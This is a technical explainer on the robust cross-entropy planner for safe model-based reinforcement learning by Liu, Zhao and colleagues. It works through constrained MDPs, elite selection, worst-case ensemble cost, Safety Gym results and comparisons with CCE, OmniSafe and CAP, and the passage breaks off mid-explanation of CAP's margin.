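# The robust cross-entropy method for safe reinforcement learning, and how the CMU Safe AI Lab built on it

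## Learning to act safely when neither the environment nor the danger is known

The robust cross-entropy method (RCE) is a planning method for safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that must avoid harm while they learn by trial and error. Zuxin Liu, Ding Zhao and four co-authors introduced it in October 2020. The agent starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions or what counts as dangerous. Its only information about danger is a signal that changes from 0 to 1 when it violates a constraint. It uses this signal and its observations to learn a model of the environment and a model of the danger, and then searches for actions that should earn reward without a violation.

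The method is most useful for training robots whose mistakes are costly but tolerable. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, give the example of a tomato-picking robot that damages fruit but hurts nobody. They accept that an agent without prior knowledge will inevitably violate constraints early in training, and they aim to keep the number of violations small. They also suggest training in a simulator or on old records of unsafe behavior before putting the robot to work.

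Liu, Hongyi Zhou, Baiming Chen, Sicheng Zhong, Martial Hebert and Zhao wrote the 2020 preprint. They first called it *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* and changed "Safe" to "Constrained" in a March 2021 revision, so the same work circulates under two titles. A shorter version, under the older title and without Hebert, appeared at a workshop on security and safety in machine learning at the ICLR 2021 conference. The *Model-based Algorithms* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, labels it an ICML 2022 workshop paper, but the workshop paper's header reads ICLR 2021.

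Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, directs the CMU Safe AI Lab. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Safe AI Lab* page, the lab develops reliable, explainable and verifiable learning methods for consequential applications in uncertain and changing environments.

### Reward, cost and the constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

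The example in the 2020 work comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments. A small robot must drive to a goal circle, which jumps to a new random place each time the robot arrives. The robot must not enter areas called hazards or touch objects called vases. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 1, and every time step with a violation adds a cost of 1. The quickest way to collect reward is to ignore the hazards and drive straight at the goal. The robot has only sensor data, such as lidar readings, and it is hard to write a formula that turns a lidar reading into "inside a hazard". The experiments made this easier by replacing the simulated lidar with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, because a model of the dynamics is easier to learn from those.

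A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, object that nobody can work out the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. If it is too small the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing at all. They recommend keeping the two concerns apart in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent solves

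$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ its expected total reward, $J_c$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the cost limit, which a person chooses. Both totals usually include a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later steps count less. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### Four things that researchers call safety

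The CMDP formula limits expected cost, which is an average over episodes. A policy that has no violations in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth therefore satisfies a limit of 25 per episode.

A stricter requirement is zero cost at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some require safety at each step with probability one, and researchers use these when the agent must stay safe even while it learns.

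Wachi and colleagues relate the averaged requirement to the strict one using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.05, at least 95% of runs are free of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this idea. Over $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe step has a cost of $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$, so the total equals the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the probability of any failure at or below $\delta$. With no discounting, this guarantee holds exactly. The converse does not hold, because a policy that fails rarely but for long stretches can meet the probability target and still exceed the cost limit.

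With a limit of 25, the inequality is trivially true. With a limit of 0, violations must have probability zero, because costs are never negative and any chance of a violation would make their expected total positive. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore sets the limit to 0 for all its baselines when the target is almost-sure safety. However, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of 0 can lead to poor reward.

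Limiting violations during training is a separate goal, because a policy can be safe by the end of training after being very unsafe while it learned. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework does not by itself describe how to evaluate or achieve safe exploration, and they propose measuring the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. A total or an average does not show how the violations are spread over time. For example, ten separate one-step contacts with a hazard give the same total as one ten-step stay inside it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore adds a metric based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

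Finally, "safe" can mean that someone has proved a bound on violations under certain assumptions, for instance that the agent starts from a policy that is already safe.

The planner looks for the actions with the highest discounted reward subject to $c(s_{t+1}) = 0$ at every planned step, where $s_{t+1}$ is the next state and $c$ is the cost. The agent knows neither the true dynamics nor the true cost, so it can only enforce zero *predicted* cost. As evidence of safety, Liu and colleagues report the number of actual violations per episode and over the first 10,000 training steps, but they prove no bound on violations.

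### Learning a policy directly

Model-free methods adjust the policy from experience without learning to predict the environment. The standard way to add a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which makes the penalty adjustable. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and cost.
2. Improve the policy on the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the current price of a violation.
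3. Update the price by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, with step size $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ never below zero, so that it rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack.
4. Repeat.

The third step is the weak one, because the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit, and estimating the cost takes many steps of real behavior. In the Lagrangian baseline that Liu and colleagues ran, each round of training used 30,000 of the 10 million total steps.

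Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to stay within the limit at every update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the policy move only a short distance each time, inside a "trust region" of size $\delta$ (a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities may drift from the old ones, and unrelated to the failure probability above). Within that region they pick the policy with the best estimated reward whose estimated cost stays below $d$. For this update they prove that

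$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\pi_{k+1}$ is the new policy and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old.

The guarantee is real but loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the values Liu and colleagues use in their baselines, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. A discounted sum of 0-or-1 costs cannot exceed 100 at that $\gamma$, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ passes roughly 0.07. In practice, the algorithm also only approximates the update in the theorem. Achiam and colleagues successfully enforced constraints on simulated walking robots, but Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym.

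Liu and colleagues object that both approaches require the agent to keep violating constraints to gather enough unsafe data to learn from, which rules them out where violations have serious consequences. They add that combining cost with the reward can corrupt the optimization when the task and the constraint conflict.

### Learning a model and planning with it

A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to choose actions. Because it can try thousands of action sequences inside the model, it needs fewer steps in the real environment. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched the final performance of leading model-free methods on several tasks. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it used 8 times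 fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, both model-free.

An agent can commit real violations only on steps it takes in the real environment, so learning from fewer of those steps can reduce violations. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred commits 100 violations in 10,000 steps and 100,000 in 10 million. However, a model-based agent that plans for reward alone will quickly learn to drive through hazards, and a poor model can make a dangerous plan appear safe.

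Earlier work on safe model-based learning often used Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit a smooth function to data and estimate the uncertainty at each point. They learn quickly from little data, but Chua and colleagues note that they scale badly as the number of dimensions grows, and that the usual versions assume a smoothness that fails when a robot makes or breaks contact with something. Liu and colleagues object mainly that most safe model-based methods assume either that the dynamics are known beforehand or that the constraint has a known structure, and neither holds for their robot. Research using Gaussian processes continues, for example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

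Instead of a Gaussian process, Liu and colleagues use three tools that Chua and colleagues had already combined for tasks without constraints.

**Model predictive control (MPC)** uses a dynamics model to choose actions. At each time step, the agent searches for a good short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again. Replanning from fresh observations stops prediction errors from accumulating over a whole episode. However, the agent must solve a search problem at every step, and it doesn't account for dangers beyond the end of its plan, which was eight steps long in the 2020 experiments.

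**The cross-entropy method (CEM)** searches for a good action sequence. It starts with a broad probability distribution over sequences, typically a Gaussian, and draws a batch of candidates. The model predicts each candidate's outcome, and CEM scores the candidates by predicted reward. It keeps the best few, called the elites, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to them, so the next batch falls closer to the elites. Liu and colleagues drew 500 candidates per round, kept 12, and stopped after about eight rounds, or sooner if the elites had become nearly identical. Random shooting, a simpler alternative, draws all its candidates at once (5,000 in their comparison) and takes the best, so it can't use early results to guide later sampling.

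**An ensemble** shows the planner where its model is unreliable. A single neural network gives a definite prediction even for an unfamiliar state, and a network that also outputs its own variance gives arbitrary values there. Chua and colleagues trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and diverge far from the data, so their divergence serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would remove. Randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise, would remain however much the agent learned. The measure is imperfect because five networks with similar training can all be wrong in the same way.

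Ordinary CEM has no safety constraint and ranks candidate plans by a single score. The obvious way to make it avoid hazards is to subtract a large penalty from the score of any plan with a predicted violation. Liu and colleagues used this version, penalized CEM, as a baseline. Their own method changes which candidates can become elites.

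## How the robust cross-entropy planner chooses an action

RCE searches for a new plan at every time step, using a learned dynamics model and a learned cost model, which predicts whether a state violates a constraint. Liu and colleagues start from some initial data and then run a loop:

1. Train both models on the data collected so far.
2. Observe the current state and search for the best sequence of eight actions.
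3. Carry out the first action, then observe the next state and the cost signal.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2 until the episode ends.
5. Return to step 1, and stop once performance no longer improves.

The agent retrains only between episodes, so if it drives into a hazard that its cost model failed to recognize, it can repeat the mistake before the episode ends. In the code repository *Constrained Model-based RL with Robust Cross Entropy Method*, Zuxin Liu gives an example command that allows up to 25 rounds of training for the simpler robot on the easier level, and warns that training may take several hours.

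### Predicting states and violations

The dynamics model is an ensemble of four neural networks for the Point robot and five for the Car, a four-wheeled vehicle. Each network has three layers of 1,024 units and learns from 80% of the data. Training reduces the squared error in the network's prediction of the next state.

Chua and colleagues' networks also output a variance to represent randomness in the environment. Liu and colleagues omit it because they assume a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so any spread among the predictions counts as epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also tried dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it, but it predicted less accurately than the ensemble.

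The agent does not have to learn the reward function, so the planner can calculate the reward of any predicted state directly, for instance from the robot's progress toward the goal.

The cost model is a single classifier that labels a state 0 (safe) or 1 (violation). Liu and colleagues train it with LightGBM, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. They use 400 trees with at most 12 leaves each.

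The classifier is hard to train mainly because violations are rare. If 1% of the recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is right 99% of the time but useless to the planner. Liu and colleagues chose LightGBM partly because they expected it to handle this imbalance better than a single neural network would. They also keep safe and unsafe states in separate buffers, and limit how many safe examples the classifier is trained on for each unsafe one. This probably makes the classifier predict too many violations, but that is less dangerous than missing them. The unsafe buffer also lets the agent keep learning from old violations without committing new ones.

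The classifier labels one state at a time, so it can detect that the robot is inside a hazard but not that the robot is moving too fast to avoid one. The planner can detect that danger only by simulating eight steps ahead.

### Scoring a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions $\mathcal{X} = (a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1})$, with $T = 8$. Each of the $B$ networks simulates the whole plan separately. It starts from the current state $s_0$ and uses its own prediction at each step as the input for the next, which produces $B$ predicted trajectories. Writing $s^b_{t+1}$ for the state that network $b$ predicts after action $a_t$, the planner gives the plan two scores:

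$$r(\mathcal{X}; s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}) \right)$$

$$c(\mathcal{X}; s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta^t \max_b \, c(s^b_{t+1})$$

(In the published formulas the sums run to $T$, one step past the last action.)

The planner averages the reward at each step over the networks. For the cost at each step, it takes the highest value from any network's trajectory, so the cost is 1 if any network predicts a violation.

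The planner discounts future violations much more steeply than future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward at the eighth and last step counts for 87% of its value. With $\beta = 0.4$, a violation adds 1 to the cost at the first step, 0.4 at the second, 0.16 at the third and less than 0.002 at the eighth.

Because $\beta$ is below one half, an early violation outweighs all later ones together. A plan with one violation at the first step has a cost of 1, while a plan with violations at all seven later steps has a cost of about 0.67. Sorting plans by cost therefore favors those that postpone their first violation longest. This makes some sense for an agent that replans after every action, since it may still find a way out. But the planner also ranks a plan that spends seven later steps inside a hazard as safer than one that spends only the first step there. Liu and colleagues do not explain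 why they chose 0.4.

### Searching for the best plan

RCE samples and refits like ordinary CEM, with 500 plans in each of about eight rounds. Each plan consists of 16 numbers, because both robots take two numbers per action. Only the choice of elites is different:

1. Pick out the feasible plans.
2. If there are any, sort them by reward and keep the best 12 as elites. If there are fewer than 12, keep only those.
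3. If there are none, keep the 12 plans with the lowest cost.

The search stops early if the elites' variances sum to less than 0.01, and it returns the elite with the highest reward. With four networks and eight rounds, choosing one action requires 128,000 next-state predictions.

When no plan is feasible, the algorithm as Liu and colleagues write it takes the 12 least costly plans as its elites. The agent then carries out the most rewarding elite, which may not be the safest. The algorithm has no emergency action, such as braking, for these cases.

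### Why feasible plans come first

Penalized CEM replaces the reward $r$ at each step with $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a large number. Liu and colleagues object to combined scores like this one, and give the example of a robot that moves back and forth at the edge of a fire because the goal draws it forward and the penalty pushes it back.

A one-step example shows how a combined score can mislead the search. A robot chooses one steering value, and any value below 0.7 makes it hit a hazard. The penalty is 100, and the search keeps three elites from six samples.

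| Steering | Outcome | Reward | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Hits hazard | 9 | −91 |
| 0.1 | Hits hazard | 8.5 | −91.5 |
| 0.2 | Hits hazard | 8 | −92 |
| 0.5 | Hits hazard | 6 | −94 |
| 0.8 | Safe | 5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Penalized CEM ranks the two safe values first but must select a third elite, so it adds 0.0, which has the highest reward of the unsafe values but is also the furthest from safety. The mean of its elites is 0.6, which is inside the hazard. RCE keeps only 0.8 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.9. If each method draws its next batch from a Gaussian fitted to its elites, about 59% of penalized CEM's samples will be unsafe, compared with about 2% of RCE's.

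Raising the penalty does not help, because CEM uses only the order of the scores, and any penalty above 5 puts these six samples in the same order.

If the search stopped here, both methods would still return 0.8, the best safe sample, because the mean only sets the center of the next batch. But more of penalized CEM's later samples will be unsafe, so it has fewer chances to find a good safe plan. The mean matters more in planners that execute it directly, such as the constrained cross-entropy planner in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021).

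RCE can also end up with an unsafe mean. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left by steering −0.8 or on the right by steering 0.8, the average of these two safe plans goes straight into the obstacle.

Given the same cost estimates, the two methods choose different elites only when between 1 and 11 of the 500 plans are feasible. When 12 or more are feasible, both keep the 12 feasible plans with the highest reward, provided the penalty is large enough. When none are feasible, both sort mainly by cost. The range where they differ is narrow, but it may well occur when a robot is surrounded by hazards and safe plans are hard to find.

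RCE stops searching if only one plan in the batch is feasible. That plan becomes the only elite, so the variance falls to zero and every later sample is a copy of it. In the steering example, if 1.0 were the only safe value in the batch, RCE would keep sampling 1.0 and never try 0.8, which is also safe and earns more reward. A minimum variance would prevent this, but the published algorithm does not include one.

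Besides the selection rule, penalized CEM differs from RCE in that it discounts violations by 0.98 instead of 0.4, and its formula uses an expected cost instead of the worst case. Comparing their results therefore cannot show which change caused a difference.

### What the worst case adds

Liu and colleagues justify the maximum with an example of two routes to a goal, a faster one that passes close to a fire and a slower one that stays farther away. A single inaccurate model could predict that the faster route is safe. With several models, at least one may predict a trajectory that enters the fire, and the planner will then treat the route as unsafe.

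Using the maximum cost across the networks instead of the mean has less effect than the method's name suggests. If a feasible plan must have a predicted cost of exactly zero, the same plans are feasible under both, because costs are never negative and the mean is therefore zero only when every network's cost is zero. Suppose that one of four networks predicts a violation at $t = 2$ and the other three predict none. The maximum is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the mean is $0.16/4 = 0.04$, so the plan is infeasible under both.

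Liu and colleagues give no threshold in their pseudocode, but they define the planning problem as requiring zero cost at every step and call a plan infeasible if it violates at least one constraint. On that reading, the formulas imply that replacing the maximum with the mean would leave the set of feasible plans unchanged. The protection comes from checking every network's trajectory and rejecting a plan if any of them contains a violation.

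The choice between the mean and the maximum would matter with a threshold above zero. At 0.1, for example, the plan above would pass under the mean but fail under the maximum. OmniSafe (2023) includes a version of RCE with such a threshold. It removes $\beta$, scales the predicted cost up to a 1,000-step episode, and compares the result with an adjustable cost limit. For an eight-step plan with 20 simulated trajectories, one violation in one trajectory gives a scaled cost of 125 under the maximum and 6.25 under the mean, so with a limit of 25 the plan would pass only under the mean.

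The choice also affects how the planner ranks infeasible plans, and the maximum is not always the safer option there. Suppose every plan is infeasible. For plan A, one of four networks predicts a violation at $t = 2$. For plan B, all four predict a violation at $t = 3$. The maximum gives A a cost of 0.16 and B a cost of 0.064, so RCE ranks B higher even though every network predicts that B will fail. The mean gives A a cost of 0.04 and B a cost of 0.064, which would rank A higher. The maximum doesn't account for how many networks predict a violation, so B ranks higher under it because the steep discount reduces the cost of a violation that comes one step later.

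### Errors that the worst case misses

All the networks pass their predicted states to the same cost classifier. If the classifier labels a hazard as safe, every trajectory through that hazard appears safe, however many networks there are. This error is most likely early in training, when the agent has seen few violations. Liu and colleagues recommend training in a simulator, which would supply examples of violations beforehand.

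The networks can also make the same error. They have the same design, and each trains on a sample of 80% of the data, so any two share at least three quarters of their training data. The maximum covers only the possibilities that at least one network predicts, so the true cost can exceed it. Ma and colleagues prove that a policy's true cost can exceed its predicted cost by an amount that depends on the dynamics model's error. They therefore raise the predicted cost by a safety margin that grows with the model's uncertainty.

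Because the planner plans only eight steps ahead, it may also accept a plan that ends just in front of a hazard, at a speed that makes a collision unavoidable. Replanning helps only if a safe plan still exists when the hazard comes within range. For future work, Liu and colleagues suggest a cost model that estimates risk over a longer period instead of judging a single state.

Checking every network can make the planner too cautious, because one inaccurate network is enough to make it reject a safe plan. Adding networks can only make the test stricter.

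### Comparison with the constrained cross-entropy method

The idea of selecting feasible candidates first predates the work of Liu and colleagues. They cite the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), which Wen and Topcu introduced in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Wen and Topcu describe two older motion planners that used cross-entropy search and discarded every trajectory that broke a constraint.

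CCE mainly searches for a policy instead of a plan. Each candidate is a set of policy parameters. In Wen and Topcu's experiments, the policy was a small neural network that steered a robot for 30 steps. The algorithm runs each policy to estimate its expected reward and cost. If enough candidates meet the cost limit, the ones with the highest reward among them become the elites. Otherwise, the elites are the candidates with the lowest cost.

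Liu and colleagues list two ways RCE differs from CCE. It uses the worst-case cost instead of the expected cost, and it searches for action sequences instead of policy parameters. The algorithms also differ when some candidates are feasible, but too few to fill the elite set. CCE fills the remaining places with the least costly infeasible candidates, as penalized CEM does in the steering example, whereas RCE leaves those places empty.

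Some later implementations of RCE drop this last difference. OmniSafe fills the empty places with infeasible plans, and its version of CCE differs from its RCE only in using a mean instead of the maximum. Ma and colleagues cite both methods for their planner but also use CCE's rule.

| | Penalized CEM | CCE | RCE as published | RCE in OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches for | Action sequence | Policy parameters | Action sequence | Action sequence |
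| How it measures cost | Expected, as a penalty on reward | Expected | Worst network at each step, discounted by 0.4 | Worst simulated trajectory at each step, without a discount |
| Elites when too few candidates are feasible | Feasible ones plus the best-scoring infeasible ones | Feasible ones plus the least costly infeasible ones | Feasible ones only | Feasible ones plus the least costly infeasible ones |
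| Elites when none are feasible | Best penalized score | Lowest cost | Lowest cost | Lowest cost |

The most important difference for safety is that RCE tests candidate plans in its learned model and executes only the first action of the chosen plan in the environment. CCE is model-free, so it must test each candidate policy in the environment or a simulator, and an unsafe policy run on a real robot would actually violate the safety constraints. Wen and Topcu expect CCE to need more data than gradient-based methods because it does not use past experience to predict how an untried policy will perform.

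CCE can handle some constraints that RCE cannot, because its cost can depend on a whole trajectory, for example on whether the robot reached the goal without entering a forbidden region. RCE adds up costs that each depend on a single state.

Wen and Topcu also prove that, under several technical assumptions, CCE's search distribution converges, though possibly to a solution that is only locally optimal. One assumption is that the number of samples grows from round to round. RCE draws 500 samples in every round and stops after about eight rounds, so the proof does not apply to it.

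## What the experiments show about constraint satisfaction

Liu and colleagues tested RCE on Safety Gym's Goal task, with two robots and two levels of difficulty. The *Goal* page for Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, and ten of each at level 2. The goal's position can change during an episode, but the rest of the layout changes only between episodes.

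The robot earns a bonus for reaching the goal. At each step, it also earns a small reward for moving closer to the goal and loses some for moving away. The planner looks only eight steps ahead, so with the bonus alone, most plans would end before the robot reached the goal, and the planner could not rank them.

The Point robot comes with Safety Gym, but Liu and colleagues built their own Car, with one actuator for steering and one for driving, and tuned some actuator settings by hand. Their Car results are therefore not directly comparable with results for Safety Gym's standard Car.

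The experiments compared RCE with five baselines. Two of them, penalized versions of CEM and random shooting, plan with the same kinds of learned models as RCE and subtract a penalty for predicted violations. The other three are model-free: CPO, the Lagrangian method built on trust region policy optimization (TRPO-Lagrangian), and plain TRPO, which ignores the safety constraints. Each method ran on each task with three random seeds.

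In the workshop version, Liu and colleagues say they rank methods by cost per episode, with lower being better, and compare rewards only when the costs are equal. Taken literally, this rule ranks a robot that parks in a safe place above one that reaches dozens of goals with a single violation, so rewards also matter when comparing the methods.

### Violations in the first 10,000 steps

Liu and colleagues counted violations over the first 10,000 training steps:

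| Task | RCE | Penalized CEM | Random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The counting script in the liuzuxin repository averages the cost across runs before summing it, so these violation counts are means of three runs. The published table gives no spread. It is also unclear whether the counts include violations that occurred while collecting the algorithm's initial data.

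RCE had the fewest violations on every task, and penalized CEM had 3 to 15 times as many. RCE's advantage was smaller on level 2, which has more obstacles. Liu and colleagues describe RCE's violation rates as near zero, which fits level 1 but not level 2. On Point Goal 2, RCE averaged 23 violations per 1,000 steps.

Random shooting had about ten times as many violations as RCE on Point Goal 1. The way RCE selects elites cannot fully explain this gap, because random shooting has no elites. With a large enough penalty, random shooting would pick a plan with no predicted violation whenever its 5,000 samples contained one. One possible reason for the gap is that the penalty was too small to outweigh the reward. Liu and colleagues call the penalty large, but they do not give its value in their list of settings.

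Each agent learns from the data it collects, so training results reflect both the planner and the data. To isolate the planner's effect, Liu and colleagues ran the three planners on Point Goal 1 with the same fixed dynamics model, cost model and random seed. RCE had the lowest cost throughout. When the robot faced a difficult layout at around 1,000 steps, the costs of penalized CEM and random shooting jumped. RCE had no violations, but its reward fell.

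This test shows that the planner itself makes a difference, at least for one seed on one easy task. It is unclear which part of the planner is responsible, because no experiment in the paper changes only one of the differences between RCE and penalized CEM.

RCE's lower cost came with a slightly lower reward than the other methods achieved, as one would expect when the fastest route often crosses a hazard. Liu and colleagues show reward only as learning curves, and only for three of the four tasks, so the exact difference is hard to determine.

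Liu and colleagues consider some of the remaining violations tolerable and would confine the rest to simulation, calling it unrealistic to let a real robot violate constraints repeatedly to collect data. But violations in a simulator do little harm, so having few of them is less of an advantage. The method's usefulness then depends on whether the learned models remain accurate on a real robot, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

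### The comparison with model-free methods

Liu and colleagues left the model-free methods out of their table because their violation counts were several orders of magnitude larger. They trained TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 10 per episode. These agents had no incentive to go below 10, so ranking by lowest cost puts them at a disadvantage. Setting a lower limit did not solve the problem, because both methods then lost much of their reward on Point Goal 2.

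The paper miscalculates its gain in sample efficiency. Liu and colleagues write that the model-based planners converge on Point Goal 1 after 5,000 steps and TRPO after 4 million, and call this 80 times more efficient, but the ratio is 800. The March 2021 revision compares 10,000 steps with 4 million for TRPO-Lagrangian and gives a factor of 40 instead of 400. The workshop version omits the efficiency ratio.

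Even the corrected ratio is uncertain, because RCE and the model-free baselines may have received different inputs. RCE received object coordinates instead of lidar readings, and neither the paper nor the repository's instructions specify which the baselines used. If the baselines had to learn from lidar, part of the gap comes from the difference in inputs. A large advantage is still plausible, since Chua and colleagues found that a similar planner needed much less training data than model-free methods.

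Using coordinates instead of lidar readings also makes it easier to learn which states are unsafe. Liu and colleagues motivate their method with constraints that nobody can write as a formula over lidar readings. Given the coordinates of a hazard's center, the formula only has to check whether the robot's distance from the center is less than the hazard's radius. The classifier still had to learn this rule from 0-or-1 signals, but the experiments do not test the harder lidar problem that motivates the paper.

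### OmniSafe's benchmark

The OmniSafe developers later ran their own versions of RCE and several related planners on Point Goal 1 and Car Goal 1. They trained each for one million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 1 per episode. PETS, a planner by Chua and colleagues, ignores cost.

| Planner | Car Goal 1: reward | Car Goal 1: cost | Point Goal 1: reward | Point Goal 1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
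| PETS | 33.07 ± 1.33 | 61.20 ± 7.23 | 27.66 ± 0.07 | 49.16 ± 2.69 |
| RCE | 29.08 ± 1.63 | 1.02 ± 0.88 | 25.39 ± 0.28 | 2.46 ± 0.58 |
| CCE | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 |
| CAP | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |

Compared with PETS, RCE reduced cost by 98% on Car Goal 1 and 95% on Point Goal 1, and kept about 90% of the reward. But on Point Goal 1 its average cost was still more than twice the limit after a million steps. The planner enforces the limit only on predicted cost, and the real cost can be higher.

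RCE and CCE scored about the same. In OmniSafe they differ only in that RCE uses the maximum cost over the simulated trajectories and CCE uses the mean, so comparing them comes close to the ablation missing from the 2020 work. On its face, the comparison shows no safety benefit from using the maximum.

However, with a limit of 1, using the worst-case cost instead of the mean was unlikely to change which plans were rejected. In the earlier example of an eight-step plan, the scaled cost was 125 under the maximum and 6.25 under the mean, so both planners would reject the plan. They could disagree about a plan's feasibility if the model predicted fractional costs. This can happen in OmniSafe, which replaces the separate classifier with a dynamics model that also predicts cost. A looser limit, such as 25, would test the difference better.

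The benchmark also measures cost after training, so it does not test the claim that the original method commits few violations during the first 10,000 steps. OmniSafe's model-based environments have lidar off by default, so RCE probably had the easier inputs here too.

SafeLOOP, from Sikchi, Zhou and Held's *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, had by far the lowest cost. In OmniSafe's (2023) implementation, it takes the worst cost over trajectories, as RCE does, but draws some of its candidate plans from a learned policy. It also estimates the reward that would follow after the plan ends, but not the cost, so its safety does not come from predicting violations beyond the end of the plan. Its reward was 10% lower than RCE's on Point Goal 1 and 24% lower on Car Goal 1. SafeLOOP and RCE differ in too many ways, including how widely they sample actions, for the benchmark to show what lowered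 the cost.

### What a guarantee would require

Ma and colleagues derive the safety margin in their method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), from a bound on the true cost. When costs are never negative, it can be written as

$$J_c(\pi) \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_{\max}\, u(s_t,a_t) \big)\right].$$

The expectation $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}$ is over trajectories that the learned model predicts. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total of discounted future cost. The term $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states.

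At each step, the model may predict the wrong next state with probability at most $u$, and a wrong prediction can underestimate future cost by at most $V_{\max}$. Adding this possible error for every step to the predicted cost gives an upper bound on the true cost, so a policy that keeps the bound within the limit is safe in the real environment.

Even a small model error makes the margin large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, $V_{\max}$ is 100. A model error of 1% then adds 0.99 to the cost of a step, almost as much as a violation that is certain to happen.

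To use the bound, the agent also needs a value for $u$, although it does not know the true dynamics. Ma and colleagues prove one only for problems with finitely many states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,\ln\big(4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta\big)}{8\,n(s,a)}}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. With this margin, any policy that satisfies the raised cost constraint also satisfies the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A slightly larger margin, with the number of training episodes inside the logarithm, extends the guarantee to every policy the agent uses during training.

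This is much stronger than anything Liu and colleagues prove, but it takes a lot of data. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, or 256 state-action pairs. Their agent collected 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 per pair. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $u \approx 1.16$ at that count, even though a difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1. Reducing $u$ to 0.01 would take about 800,000 samples per pair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proven margin can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint.

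In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust the scale $\kappa$ after each episode:

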